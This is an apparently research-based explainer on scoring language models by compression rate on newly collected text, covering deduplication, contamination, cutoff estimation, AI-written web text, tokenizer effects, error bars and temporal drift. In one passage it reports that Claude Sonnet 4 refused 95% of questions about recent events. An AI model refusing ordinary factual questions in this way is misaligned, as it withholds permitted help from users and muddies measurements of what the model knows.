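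MinHash treats each document as a set of shingles, which are overlapping runs of a few words. With three-word shingles, "snow fell last night in Oslo" contains four: "snow fell last", "fell last night", "last night in" and "night in Oslo". Replacing "Oslo" with "Bergen" changes only the last shingle. The two sentences therefore share three of their five distinct shingles, so their Jaccard similarity (the shared fraction) is 0.6.

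A hash function then gives every shingle a number that looks random but is always the same for that shingle. The program keeps only the smallest number from each document. Each of the five shingles is equally likely to have the smallest number. The two documents have the same minimum exactly when that shingle is one of the three they share, so the chance of a match is 3/5, which is the Jaccard similarity. Repeating this with 128 different hash functions gives each document a signature of 128 numbers, and the fraction of numbers that match estimates the similarity to within about 0.04.

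Comparing every pair of signatures would still take too long in a large collection. Locality-sensitive hashing avoids this by splitting each signature into bands, for example 16 bands of eight numbers, and checking only pairs that match on at least one whole band. In this example, two documents with similarity J are checked with probability 1 − (1 − J⁸)¹⁶.

| Similarity | Chance that the program checks the pair |
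|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 6% |
| 0.8 | 95% |
| 0.9 | 99.99% |

MinHash compares whole documents, so it misses quotations. Suppose a fifth of a new 1,000-word article is quoted from an old article of the same length. The two articles share about a ninth of their distinct shingles, and the chance that the program would check this pair is less than one in a million. The collector has to search for long runs of identical words to find quotations.

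Removing duplicates within the new collection also does not remove copies of older text, so the collector has to search older text too. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) did a similar search in *Dated Data* to study the training data of old models. They indexed nearly 4 trillion tokens of public training data and searched it for the opening 512 words of each of several thousand Wikipedia articles. They then computed the edit distance (the number of single-character changes that turn one text into another) between the ten best matches and the article's past versions. A match counted as a copy if the distance was less than 20% of its length. A collector could run the same search on new samples, but it would not cover any company's private training data.

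### Balancing languages

Tan and colleagues sample evenly across languages in their non-English encyclopedia category so that the few largest editions don't dominate it. The choice of languages can greatly affect a ranking. Among their models with more than 20 billion weights, compression rates ranged from 6.98% to 7.86% on English encyclopedia articles and from 6.09% to 9.63% on non-English ones.

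Collecting the same number of documents in each language does not give the languages equal weight. Within a category, Tan and colleagues divide the total bits by the total bytes, so a language with more bytes counts for more. In UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, an English letter takes one byte, a Russian letter two and most Chinese characters three. Computing a separate rate for each language and averaging the rates would make the languages count equally.

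### Old text with a recent date

A newly published page can consist mostly of old text. Websites reprint old articles under the current date, and writers of online fiction post the same story on a second site years later. Programmers often fork a project, which means copying all of it, so a repository created this week may contain files from ten years ago. A revised preprint gets a new date, although most of its text may be unchanged. New articles also quote laws, speeches and earlier papers.

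Edited pages cause the same problem on a larger scale. Monthly snapshots of Wikipedia, which Li and colleagues used in 2024 to follow models over time, repeat most of the previous month's text. Because log loss is a sum over tokens, the evaluator can give the model the whole page as context but count only the bits and bytes of the passages that editors added during the window.

A model may have been trained on text from a source that its developer excluded, because other sites copy that text. The developers of FalconRW, an early open model, excluded Wikipedia's own site, but Cheng and colleagues found near copies of Wikipedia articles from other sites in the training data. In C4, a widely used training set whose developers had removed repeated passages, Cheng and colleagues found two documents that differed only in spacing.

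Even a small amount of old text in the test can change a ranking. Suppose two models both compress new text to 6% of its size, and 3% of the bytes in the test are old. Model A has memorised the old passages and compresses them to 0.5%, while model B compresses them to 6%. A's overall rate is 0.97 × 6 + 0.03 × 0.5 = 5.835%, which is 0.165 percentage points better than B's, although the two predict new text equally well. The top two models on Tan and colleagues' July 2026 leaderboard, at 6.00% and 6.24%, are 0.24 points apart, so this error would be more than two thirds of the gap. The second, third and fourth models are only 0.02 points apart, so if one of them had memorised the old text as A has, 0.4% of old text would be enough to reverse the order of two of them.

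The example makes two worst-case assumptions. The first is that the model recalls the old text almost perfectly, because a rate of 0.5% is 0.04 bits per byte. A model is likely to do that only for text that occurred many times in its training data. Text that common, such as a standard software licence, is probably in every company's data, and if both models have memorised it equally well, the gap between them doesn't change. Old text is most likely to distort a ranking if one company trained on it repeatedly and its rivals didn't have it, as with a licensed news archive. The second assumption is that the old text is spread over the whole test. The leaderboard's overall score is the plain average of 14 categories, so 3% of old text in a single category would move it by only about 0.01 points.

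### Finding a model's real cutoff

Companies sometimes give no training cutoff or a wrong one, and asking the model is unreliable. Pęzik and colleagues estimate cutoffs by testing models with questions about dated events. They gathered about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, used a language model to draft about 8,400 questions, and hand-picked 1,713 whose answers nobody could reliably have known in advance, such as the date of an actor's death. Each model under test answers all the questions, and another model grades the answers from 0 to 2. On a sample of 500 questions, its grades agreed closely with those of two human annotators.

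An algorithm called PELT then finds the dates at which the grades drop. It divides the sequence of grades into segments to minimize the total of how far the grades lie from their segment's average, plus a fixed penalty for each cut. Because of the penalty, it cuts only where the change is large.

The table compares the results for five models with the dates their developers stated and the dates the models gave when asked. The row for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from Pęzik and colleagues' live leaderboard.

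| Model | Stated cutoff | Model's own answer | Dates of detected drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | September 2021 | September 2021, April 2022 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | August 2025 | none listed | August 2022, January 2025 |

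GPT-3.5 Turbo was apparently trained on some text about events up to seven months after its stated cutoff, so a collection window starting in October 2021 would have been too early.

A detected date earlier than the stated one doesn't show that the developer was wrong. On the live leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 1.40 on events from 2024, 1.09 on January 2025, 0.62 on February, 0.46 on April and zero on June. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored zero in every month from February to June. Claude Opus 4.5 therefore seems to have learned something about events after January 2025, where the algorithm found the last drop. People go on writing about an event for months, so any training set contains relatively little text about events from its final weeks, and a test of news knowledge tends to date the cutoff too early.

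Assistants also refuse to answer some questions, and a refusal may reflect post-training rather than a lack of knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 95% of the questions about events after December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues therefore describe their estimate as the earliest probable cutoff. Signs that a model has knowledge from after its stated cutoff are a good reason to start collecting text later, but a lack of such signs is a poor reason to start earlier.

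An evaluator can date a base model's training data from log loss alone, which is useful because a base model may not answer questions reliably. Cheng and colleagues did this in 2024 with perplexity, a measure that rises and falls with the average log loss per token. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and found which month's versions each model predicted best. For three models trained on the Pile, a public data set, that month was March 2020, the date of the Pile's copy of Wikipedia. The method gave consistent results with as few as 100 articles.

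The result for RedPajama, another open model, was years too early. Its training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but it best predicted versions from mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found that over 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023, mostly from general web crawls, which pick up many old copies. The models are obsolete, but the same error can still occur because a model best predicts the version that appears most often in its training data, which can be much older than the latest one.

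For downloadable models, it is safer to base the window on the release date. Tests of knowledge and log loss are most useful for models on company servers and for checking published scores.

### Text written by other models

Visokay and colleagues estimate that in August 2026 language models had written or edited text on about 24% of the web pages a crawler could reach. They took 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and corrected for the errors of two programs that detect AI writing. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

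Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, found signs of AI authorship on only 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. They also used Common Crawl, and their detector was one of the two that Visokay and colleagues used. But they report the share of pages that the detector flagged, without correcting for its errors. If a detector flags a fraction f of human pages and a fraction s of AI pages, then

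true share = (flagged share − f) / (s − f).

In 2021, before ChatGPT was released, the Pew detector flagged about 1% of .com pages, so f is about 1%. For a flagged share of 10% to correspond to a true share of 24%, s would have to be about 38%, meaning the detector missed about six in ten AI pages. That seems like too many, so the two teams probably also differ in how much AI editing they count and which pages they include. Language makes the gap harder to explain, because Visokay and colleagues found more AI text on English pages than on others.

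A crawl mixes new pages with old ones, so a collector of new text needs a separate figure for how many new pages are AI-generated. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship on more than a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* reports that researchers from Imperial College London, the Internet Archive and Stanford University classified about 35% of newly published websites as fully or partly AI-generated by mid-2025.

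The share varies by source. In the Pew samples from 2026, the detector flagged about 9% of .com pages but around 1% of .edu and .gov pages. Visokay and colleagues estimate 11.6% for the sites that other important sites link to most, and 27.5% for the least connected ones. They also cite an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025, which detected AI use in roughly 9%, mostly in small local papers.

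These figures may not hold for new preprints or encyclopedia articles. Anyone who collects such text should run a detector on the sample, and also on similar text from before 2022 to measure how often the detector flags human writing.

AI-written text is a problem because it tends to favour the model that wrote it. When model Q generates text by drawing each token from its own probabilities, Q is the source of the text, so its divergence from the source is zero. No other model can have a lower expected loss on that text, however well it predicts human writing. A model with probabilities close to Q's, perhaps from training on Q's output or on much the same data, will also have a small divergence.

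This argument only partly applies to real web text. The writer usually gave the model a prompt that the evaluator can't see, and may have edited the result. Many services also adjust a model's probabilities so that it chooses likely words more often. The text usually comes from an assistant, while the evaluator may be scoring the base model it was built from. The advantage is therefore likely but not guaranteed, and its size has to be measured. Even a small advantage could be enough to change the ranking. If a quarter of the bytes were AI-written and one model compressed them by one percentage point more than its rival, it would gain 0.25 points overall, slightly more than the gap between the top two models on the July 2026 leaderboard.

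Removing flagged text is only a partial remedy. Binoculars, the other detector that Visokay and colleagues used, compares how predictable a text is to two related language models. Such a filter selects documents partly by log loss, so it may penalise models that resemble the ones inside the detector. Binoculars also works poorly in some languages, and it caught only 15% of the AI writing on a benchmark of non-English text. The collector can publish scores with and without the flagged documents and treat any ranking that differs between them as unsettled.

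### Private text

Private text avoids the problem of dates, because it can be old as long as it has never left its owner's hands. The best-known example is OpenAI's own code. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted the model's final log loss on a data set derived from its internal codebase, which it had kept out of the training data. OpenAI trained smaller models by the same method and fitted their losses to the curve

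L(C) = aCᵇ + c,

where C is the computing power used in training and c is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run, and reports that the final loss matched it closely.

OpenAI states that the smaller models used "at most 10,000x less compute", which readers usually take to mean a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute or less. Elsewhere in the same report, OpenAI says it based its predictions on models that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute, so the largest of these may have used more than a ten-thousandth, though the forecast is impressive either way.

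OpenAI was still using this code two years later. In a recorded 2025 discussion about training GPT-4.5, its staff called the internal codebase their best held-out set. They also warned that if held-out text is too similar to the training data, a change that only helps a model memorise will seem to make it smarter. Deciphr AI's summary of the recording, *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, quotes a speaker who did not want held-out text to appear in the training data even "to the slightest degree".

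Private text is very useful to a company that compares its own models. The company can reuse the same text for years, which it can't do with a public collection, so scores stay comparable from one generation of models to the next. It also controls the training data, so it can search that data for copies of the text.

Outsiders gain much less, because they can't inspect OpenAI's code, repeat the measurement or run a rival's model on the code. They also would not know if the code had been included in the training data by accident, as Cursor's was. A private codebase also contains some text that models have been trained on, since programmers copy public code into their projects. If engineers write new code with the company's own models, later tests on that code will tend to favour those models.

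An independent evaluator can run a downloadable model on their own computers without revealing their private text, but testing a model on a company's servers requires sending the text to the company. The evaluator must then trust the company to keep it out of the next model's training data.

The evaluator can make a private test partly checkable by publishing a cryptographic hash of the text before the test. The hash is a short string that anyone can compute from the text, but nobody can feasibly find a different text with the same hash. When the evaluator later releases the text, readers can confirm that it has not changed and repeat the scoring on any model whose weights are public. The hash cannot prove that nobody saw the text earlier.

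## Computing the score and comparing two models

Scoring a model on the test text takes one pass over each document and a little arithmetic. The arithmetic is easy to get slightly wrong, and choices about context, averaging and error can shift a score by more than the gap between two leading models.

### From raw text to a compression rate

The evaluator records the probability that the model gave to each true token. For a document of n bytes,

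code length in bits = −Σ log₂ p(token | earlier tokens)

bits per byte = code length / n

compression rate = 100 × code length / (8n).

The top score on the July 2026 leaderboard, a compression rate of 6.00%, is 0.48 bits per byte, and the runner-up's 6.24% is 0.4992. The difference of 0.24 percentage points is 0.0192 bits per byte. If both models compressed a 10,000-byte document, the leader's file would be 192 bits, or 24 bytes, shorter.

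Most software reports the mean loss per token in nats, which are units based on the natural logarithm. *Byte Language Models* (2026) converts it with

bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) × (mean loss in nats / ln 2).

Since ln 2 is about 0.693, an evaluator who forgets to divide by it reports a score 31% too low.

The byte count should be the length of the original text in UTF-8, regardless of how the tokenizer processes it. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) follows this rule and also leaves out the loss on end-of-text markers, because they correspond to no bytes. Some programs skip the first token because nothing comes before it. That token may be two bytes long under one tokenizer and eight under another, so skipping it can mean that two models are scored on different text. Putting a start marker before the document avoids this problem, because the model can then give the first token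 a probability too.

Scoring a fixed number of tokens per model is also a mistake. Longer tokens cover more of the collection, so models with different tokenizers are scored on different texts.

### Why loss per token misleads

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports scores for five models on 2023 versions of Wikipedia articles, about 54.8 million bytes in all. The models are old, but the table is still the clearest illustration of the problem.

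| Model | Vocabulary | Tokens (millions) | Bits per token | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32,000 | 14.3 | 2.309 | 0.603 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,000 | 14.0 | 2.393 | 0.611 |
| Qwen-7B | 152,000 | 12.4 | 2.751 | 0.622 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 126,000 | 12.8 | 2.714 | 0.635 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 65,000 | 13.5 | 2.695 | 0.665 |

ChatGLM3-6B scores better than Qwen-7B per token, at 2.695 bits against 2.751. But its tokenizer split the text into 9% more tokens, so its total code length was higher, and it scores worse per byte, at 0.665 bits against 0.622. Ranking the models per token instead of per byte also reverses the order of the bottom three.

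(The text of the paper calls the last column bits per character. Dividing it by 8 gives the paper's compression rates, so it must be bits per byte.)

### The score belongs to the model and its tokenizer together

Many papers call bits per byte "tokenizer-independent", which is too strong. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, tested the idea on models that have learned nothing. An untrained model gives each of the V tokens in its vocabulary a probability of about 1/V, so

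bits per byte = tokens per byte × log₂ V.

A larger vocabulary means fewer tokens, but each token takes more bits to encode, and the two effects don't cancel out. On English web text, the total number of bits was lowest with a vocabulary of about 24,000. At a vocabulary of 200,000, two tokenizers built by different algorithms differed by 0.88 bits per byte, more than 40 times the lead on the July leaderboard.

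That comparison overstates the problem, because training can remove such an initial advantage. By the same formula, untrained versions of the five models in the table would score between about 3.8 and 4.0 bits per byte, with Mistral-7B first and Baichuan2-7B last. The trained models score around 0.6, with Llama-2-7B first and ChatGLM3-6B last. An evaluator therefore can't correct a trained model's score by subtracting the untrained model's score.

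Schaeffer and Koyejo also prove that no metric can have all three of these desirable properties: only the true distribution gets the best score, identical predictions get identical scores, and all untrained models tie. Bits per byte has the first two, which seem the right ones to keep when choosing between finished models, since people use the model and tokenizer together.

A small lead in bits per byte is especially weak evidence of skill when it comes from the tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo studied 85 models that another researcher had trained with the same network design and documents, each with a different tokenizer. Across these models, they measured the correlation between bits per byte on a benchmark's text and the score on that benchmark. The correlation ranged from +0.02 on a grammar test to −0.30 on school mathematics, where a strong link would be close to −1.

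Bits per byte also can't show which language a model predicts best. Gemma-4-31B, the July leader, compressed non-English encyclopedia articles to 6.09% and English ones to 6.98%, but many scripts need more bytes for the same text, which lowers the rate even when the model predicts no better. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) tested this with 50 small models, each trained on one of ten languages using translations of the same material. Ranking the languages by bytes per text almost exactly reversed their ranking by bits per byte (a rank correlation of −0.94). The paper recommends comparing the total log loss on translations of the same passage. Two models can still be compared in bits per byte within one language, because both losses are divided by the same number of bytes.

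### Chunks, sliding windows and context length

A model can use only a limited number of tokens as context, so the evaluator has to split long documents into chunks. The simplest method is to score each chunk separately, but the model then has almost no context for predicting the first words of each one.

A sliding window avoids most of this problem. For example, the evaluator can move a 2,048-token window forward in steps of 512 tokens and count only the loss on the newest 512. After the first window, every counted token has at least 1,536 tokens of context. This takes about four times as much computing, because the model processes most tokens four times. Li and colleagues compared the methods on the 2023 Wikipedia text (compression rates in per cent).

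| Model | 2K chunks | 4K chunks | 8K chunks | 2K sliding window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 7.539 | 7.409 | – | 7.283 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.642 | 7.509 | 7.462 | 7.385 |
| Qwen-7B | 7.768 | 7.662 | 7.606 | 7.555 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 7.932 | 7.831 | – | 7.731 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 8.314 | 8.144 | 8.064 | 7.965 |

The short sliding window beat even the 8K chunks, probably because nearly a fifth of the tokens in an 8K chunk have fewer than 1,536 tokens of context. Moving from 2K chunks to the sliding window improved the rates by 0.20 to 0.35 points, about the size of the lead on the July leaderboard.

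The models rank in the same order in every column. The order changes only if someone compares results from different columns. For example, Qwen-7B with a sliding window (7.555%) appears to beat Mistral-7B with 2K chunks (7.642%). This can easily happen when a developer compares its own result with a number from another paper.

*Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (Xuyang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used a step of a quarter of the window, which gives the counted tokens seven eighths of the full context on average. The evaluator also has to choose the window's length. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* used 1,900 tokens for every model because it compared log loss with benchmarks whose questions all fit into 2,048 tokens. Someone choosing a model to work on whole books should use a much longer window.

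Windows with the same number of tokens still hold slightly different amounts of text for different models. On the Wikipedia articles, 2,048 tokens covered about 9,100 bytes for Qwen-7B and 8,300 for ChatGLM3-6B. Tan and colleagues avoid this difference in their main test by using a common length limit, which lets each model process every sample whole.

However, sample length alone can determine which of two models scores better. In a separate test, Tan and colleagues measured how the compression rate changed through scientific papers of up to 32 kilobytes. They spread each token's loss evenly over its bytes to compare models with different tokenizers at the same position. Qwen3-8B-Base, which can attend to every earlier token in its window, improved by 1.70 points between the second kilobyte and the second half of the 32-kilobyte range. RWKV7-G1J-7.2B, a recurrent model that carries forward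 a fixed-size summary of the earlier text, improved by 1.27 points. It began 0.07 points ahead of Qwen and finished 0.37 points behind.

### Averaging over documents and categories

Within a category, dividing total bits by total bytes gives long documents more weight. Averaging each document's bits per byte would give a 500-byte notice as much weight as a 10,000-byte article, and short documents tend to have high rates because the model predicts most of their words from little context.

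There is no correct way to weight the categories. Tan and colleagues weight their 14 categories equally, and five of these are scientific papers, five are code, one is news and one is English fiction.

These weights can change a model's rank considerably. Gemma-4-31B's lead over Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base comes almost entirely from the four categories of general text. Qwen is slightly better on scientific papers and slightly worse on code, and the two differences cancel. If each of the benchmark's five text types (papers, code, encyclopedias, news and fiction) counted equally, Gemma-4-31B would stay first but Qwen would fall from second place to sixth. The evaluator should choose the weights before seeing any scores, and publish the category scores so that readers can apply their own weights.

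### Error bars by document

Treating each token as a separate observation makes the error bars too small, even with a million bytes of test text, because the tokens in a document share an author, a subject and a format. For example, a model that never saw a protein's name in training may do badly each time the protein's abbreviation appears. Two thousand tokens from one paper therefore provide much less information than one token from each of two thousand papers.

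Miller (2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*) measured this effect on question-and-answer benchmarks, where several questions are often about the same passage. On DROP, a reading test, treating each passage as a cluster tripled the standard error. For log loss, the natural cluster is the document, or a group of related documents, such as all the files in a code repository or all the reports of one football match.

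The evaluator should also pair the comparison by taking the difference between the two models' scores on each document before computing the error. In this invented example, each document has 10,000 bytes.

| Document | Model A (bits) | Model B (bits) | A's lead (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| News report | 6,000 | 6,200 | 200 |
| Physics paper | 5,000 | 5,150 | 150 |
| Python file | 3,000 | 3,280 | 280 |
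| Short story | 7,400 | 7,538 | 138 |
| Average | 5,350 | 5,542 | 192 |

The code lengths vary widely, since a Python file is far easier to predict than a story. If the evaluator treats the two columns as separate samples, the standard error of the 192-bit lead is about 1,290 bits, so the lead looks like noise. The leads vary much less. Pairing the columns and dividing the leads' standard deviation of 64.5 bits by the square root of four gives a standard error of 32 bits, about one-fortieth of the unpaired figure, from the same data.

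When documents differ in length, let dᵢ be A's lead in bits on document i and nᵢ its size in bytes. The overall lead per byte is D = Σdᵢ / Σnᵢ, and Miller's formula for paired, clustered data becomes

standard error of D = √[Σ(dᵢ − D·nᵢ)²] / Σnᵢ.

With a few hundred documents or more, D plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is a 95% confidence interval.

A bootstrap is easier to use when the score averages several categories. The evaluator draws documents at random with replacement within each category, keeping the number per category the same, and recomputes both models' scores. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the score differences give the 95% confidence interval for the difference. Both models must be scored on the same documents in every draw, or the benefit of pairing is lost. *evalci* (2026), a software library for such comparisons, likewise resamples whole clusters.

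The library also corrects for the number of comparisons. A leaderboard of 80 models contains 3,160 pairs, and at the usual 5% level about 158 would show a statistically significant difference even if all the models were equally good. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's two-model formulas to comparisons among many models.

### How much text is enough

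*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* varied the size of a collection of web pages from 50,000 to 100 million characters and measured how strongly the models' scores correlated with their benchmark results. The correlation grew stronger up to about 3 million characters and then stopped improving.

Separating two close rivals would take more text than this. The models in that experiment ranged from 0.527 to 0.649 bits per character, and a small amount of text is enough to put such different models in roughly the right order. The paper also reports that a model's score varied across three random samples of 131 million characters, with a standard deviation of about 0.002. If this error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, it would be about 0.014 at 3 million characters, nearly as large as the July leader's advantage of 0.019 bits per byte.

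Scoring both models on the same documents removes much of the sampling error from the comparison, because a hard document is hard for both. The number of documents needed then depends on how much the difference in scores varies between documents, which an evaluator can estimate from a pilot of a few hundred. Halving the standard error takes four times as many documents, and lengthening the existing ones helps much less.

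### Scores that keep arriving

A standard 95% confidence interval is valid when the sample size is chosen in advance. Evaluators of new text often add documents every month, check the result each time, and announce a winner once the interval excludes zero. Each check is another opportunity for chance alone to produce a winner, so the risk of a false winner rises above 5%.

*Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) solves this with a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals. There is a 95% probability that all the intervals contain the true average lead up to their own dates. The evaluator can therefore check the result after every document and stop at any time. The proof uses the same kind of betting argument as the luck bound, which also holds no matter when the gambler stops.

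The intervals have to be wider in return. In a simple version for leads with a standard deviation of 1 and no heavy tails, the interval after t documents extends on each side of the observed average by

√[(t + ρ) ln((t + ρ) / (α²ρ))] / t,

where α is 0.05 and ρ is a constant that the evaluator fixes beforehand. With ρ = 100 and 1,000 documents, this is 0.096, against 0.062 for an ordinary interval. Choe and Ramdas prefer a version that estimates the variance as the data arrive.

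Their method doesn't assume that the text stays the same from month to month, or that documents are independent. It estimates the average lead so far, which may later shrink or change sign. They used it to compare win probabilities from the website FiveThirtyEight with those from Las Vegas betting odds over 25,165 baseball games. From about the 10,000th game onwards, the whole interval favoured the betting odds.

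The main theorem requires the difference between two scores to stay within a known limit, but differences in log loss have no limit. Choe and Ramdas suggest setting a minimum probability, although the score then no longer strictly rewards honest forecasts. They also offer a rescaled score, developed for yes-or-no forecasts, and a confidence sequence that needs no limit but is only approximately valid. The approximate sequence is probably the most practical option for a leaderboard that adds hundreds of documents a month.

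### What a published score must state

Another evaluator should be able to reproduce the number from the published description. It needs to include:

- the sources and dates of the text, the filters, the number of documents and bytes, and either the text or its cryptographic hash;
- the exact version of each model and tokenizer, and the numerical precision of the weights, since rounding them changes the probabilities slightly;
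- the form of Unicode and the rule for counting bytes;
- the treatment of the first token and of start and end markers;
- the context length, the chunk size or window and step, and whether context carries over from one document to the next;
- the unit, because "loss" may mean nats per token, bits per character or bits per byte;
- the weights of documents and categories in the average, with the score for each category;
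- the paired difference between models with its error, the cluster used to compute it, and the number of models compared;
- the date on which the evaluator chose the sample size, or the rule for stopping if there was no fixed size;
- a file with every document's size in bytes and its code length under each model, from which readers can recompute the averages and error bars without running the models again.

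## Separating ability from recency

Comparing two models on the same new documents can be unfair if one has a later training cutoff, even without contamination or arithmetic errors. Suppose model A's training data end in January 2026, model B's end in January 2025, and both are tested on news from July 2026. A's training data probably mention more of the ministers, companies and athletes in the articles, so B has to infer more from context. A will tend to have the lower log loss even if its developers could not have built a better model than B from B's data.

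A later training cutoff gives a model an advantage on new text because of temporal drift, the change over time in what people write about and how. Drift makes a frozen model stale, meaning that it does worse than an equally good model with newer training data. Drift can also make new text harder or easier for every predictor, including one trained on last week's news, but this effect doesn't favour the model with the later cutoff.

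### How loss grows after training ends

*Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021) measured staleness by comparing two models on each of three text collections. Both had 287 million weights and were trained on equal amounts of text. The stale model's training text contained nothing written after September 2017. The control model's training text also included documents from 2018 and 2019, in place of some older ones. Both models then predicted the same 24,000 unseen documents from 2018 and 2019. Some months are harder for any model to predict, so the paper used the gap in loss between the two models rather than the stale model's raw loss.

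They reported perplexity per word, which the table converts to bits.

| Text | Control model's training text from 2018–19 | Control model (bits per word) | Stale model (bits per word) | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT news | 6.3% | 4.40 | 4.49 | 0.09 |
| CustomNews, a larger news collection | 34.8% | 4.20 | 4.41 | 0.21 |
| Scientific abstracts | 14.5% | 4.42 | 4.53 | 0.11 |

The penalty was largest where the control model had seen the most text from the test period, and it grew over the two test years in all three collections. The two news penalties are about 0.016 and 0.04 bits per byte, assuming five or six bytes per word. The top model on the July 2026 leaderboard leads by 0.019, so a little over a year of staleness could account for a gap of that size on news.

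Predictions of proper nouns and numbers deteriorated fastest, and predictions deteriorated faster for politics and sport than for lifestyle. Common nouns still contributed most to the overall decline because there are so many of them. Lazaridou and colleagues also identified 287 words that were entirely new or had become much more frequent, such as "Novichok", the nerve agent used in a 2018 poisoning in England. The stale model's loss averaged 9.4 bits the first time one of these words appeared in a news article, about twice its loss on an ordinary word. On the second mention, the loss was 6.2 bits if the first was still in the model's context and 11.4 if it was not. A long context therefore makes up for some of a stale model's missing knowledge.

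A larger model, with 448 million weights, had a 5.5% lower perplexity than the smaller one, but its loss rose over time at a rate that did not differ significantly from the smaller model's. By late 2019 the small control model predicted text better than the large stale one. Comparing two models so close in size, both tiny by current standards, cannot show whether today's models go stale more slowly.

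### Fourteen models over 83 months

Li and colleagues ran the same kind of test on models that people actually used. They had 14 base models with 6 to 70 billion weights compress data from every month between January 2017 and November 2023. The six sources were Wikipedia articles, BBC news, code from 75 popular GitHub projects, scientific papers, BBC images and BBC audio. The images and audio were useless for studying drift because the models' compressed files were larger than the originals.

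The clearest result comes from comparing LLaMA and Llama-2, two generations of Meta's models. Most of LLaMA's training data came from 2017 to 2020, and Llama-2's ended in September 2022. The two predicted BBC news about equally well until January 2020, when LLaMA began to get worse. Llama-2 held steady until its own cutoff, then also declined sharply. The pattern was similar on Wikipedia, where the largest LLaMA trailed the largest Llama-2 by about 0.2 percentage points of compression rate over 2017–2022 and by 0.68 points in 2023.

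A rise in one model's loss does not show whether the model is stale or the text has become harder. Li and colleagues also ran gzip, which has no training data and so cannot go stale. The table shows the change in each compression rate from 2017–2022 to 2023, in percentage points. A plus sign means compression got worse.

| Compressor | Wikipedia | News | Code | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | −0.12 | +0.80 | −1.73 | −0.07 |
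| LLaMA-7B | +0.33 | +0.40 | +0.29 | −0.09 |
| Llama-2-7B | +0.22 | +0.36 | +0.13 | −0.13 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.12 | +0.40 | +0.09 | −0.09 |
| CodeLlama-7B | −0.03 | +0.22 | +0.49 | −0.18 |
| LLaMA-65B | +1.10 | +0.75 | +0.45 | −0.02 |
| Llama-2-70B | +0.62 | +0.71 | +0.27 | −0.06 |

All 14 models did worse on news from 2023, but gzip's compressed files also grew by 2.2%, compared with 4.7% for Llama-2-7B, so harder text may explain nearly half of that model's decline. On code, gzip's files shrank by almost 10%, which suggests that the newer code was more repetitive, yet every language model did worse. All 14 models improved slightly on scientific papers, perhaps, as Li and colleagues suggest, because academic writing is so uniform. A model can therefore score better on text written after its cutoff than on older text.

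The rise after a cutoff reflects both staleness and the loss of any advantage from memorisation, since the models had trained on much of the earlier text. CodeLlama, a Llama-2 model with extra training on code, had the best 2023 code score of any model in the study but also the largest decline on code, as one would expect if it had memorised part of the older code.

Li and colleagues call a model robust if its rate changes little between the two periods, and they highlight Mistral-7B as both robust and high-scoring. But seven of the nine model families had no published cutoff. Li and colleagues treated 2023 as unseen for all of them, although the models came out between February and November of that year. Mistral-7B came out in September, seven months after LLaMA, so it may have trained on some of the test period. That could explain the small change in its rate even if the model has no real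 resistance to drift.

Another weakness of the Wikipedia test is that its monthly snapshots repeat text. The average length of its 500 articles grew only from 55,000 to 61,000 characters between 2017 and 2023, so much of the "2023" text was years old. Llama-2-70B compressed that text to 4.0% of its original size, but compressed 2023 news only to 7.4%. The best large model in the July 2026 test, three years newer, compressed new English encyclopedia articles only to 6.98%. The two tests use different articles, but the gap is so wide that Llama-2-70B had probably memorized much of the Wikipedia text.

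### Old subjects under new dates

Newly written articles don't fully separate ability from recency, because new text can describe old things. *Is Your LLM Outdated?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced FreshBench, which measures each model's bits per character on dated text and fits a straight line to the results by date. A rising line means the model predicts later text less well. For most models, the line was nearly flat on Wikipedia and rose on BBC news.

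A reviewer suggested the reason, and Zhu and colleagues checked it by having GPT-4o classify about 500 texts from each source. It classified 97.8% of the Wikipedia texts as about historical matters and 91.9% of the BBC texts as about recent ones. A new article on the history of India has a recent date, but a model with an old cutoff may have been trained on all the facts in it.

Larger models declined faster on Wikipedia, where the correlation between size and rate of decline was 0.50, but not on BBC news, where it was −0.04. Staleness alone is unlikely to produce this pattern, since it should affect news most. The pattern fits better with models losing the benefit of memorisation on text written after their cutoff, because larger models memorise more and there is more for them to memorise in old encyclopedia text. This would also explain LLaMA-65B's steep decline on Wikipedia.

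FreshBench, by Zhu and colleagues, uses each model's release date as its cutoff and measures the decline from a base period of six months before release. If a model's training data ended nine months before release, the whole base period falls after its real cutoff, so the measured decline is too small.

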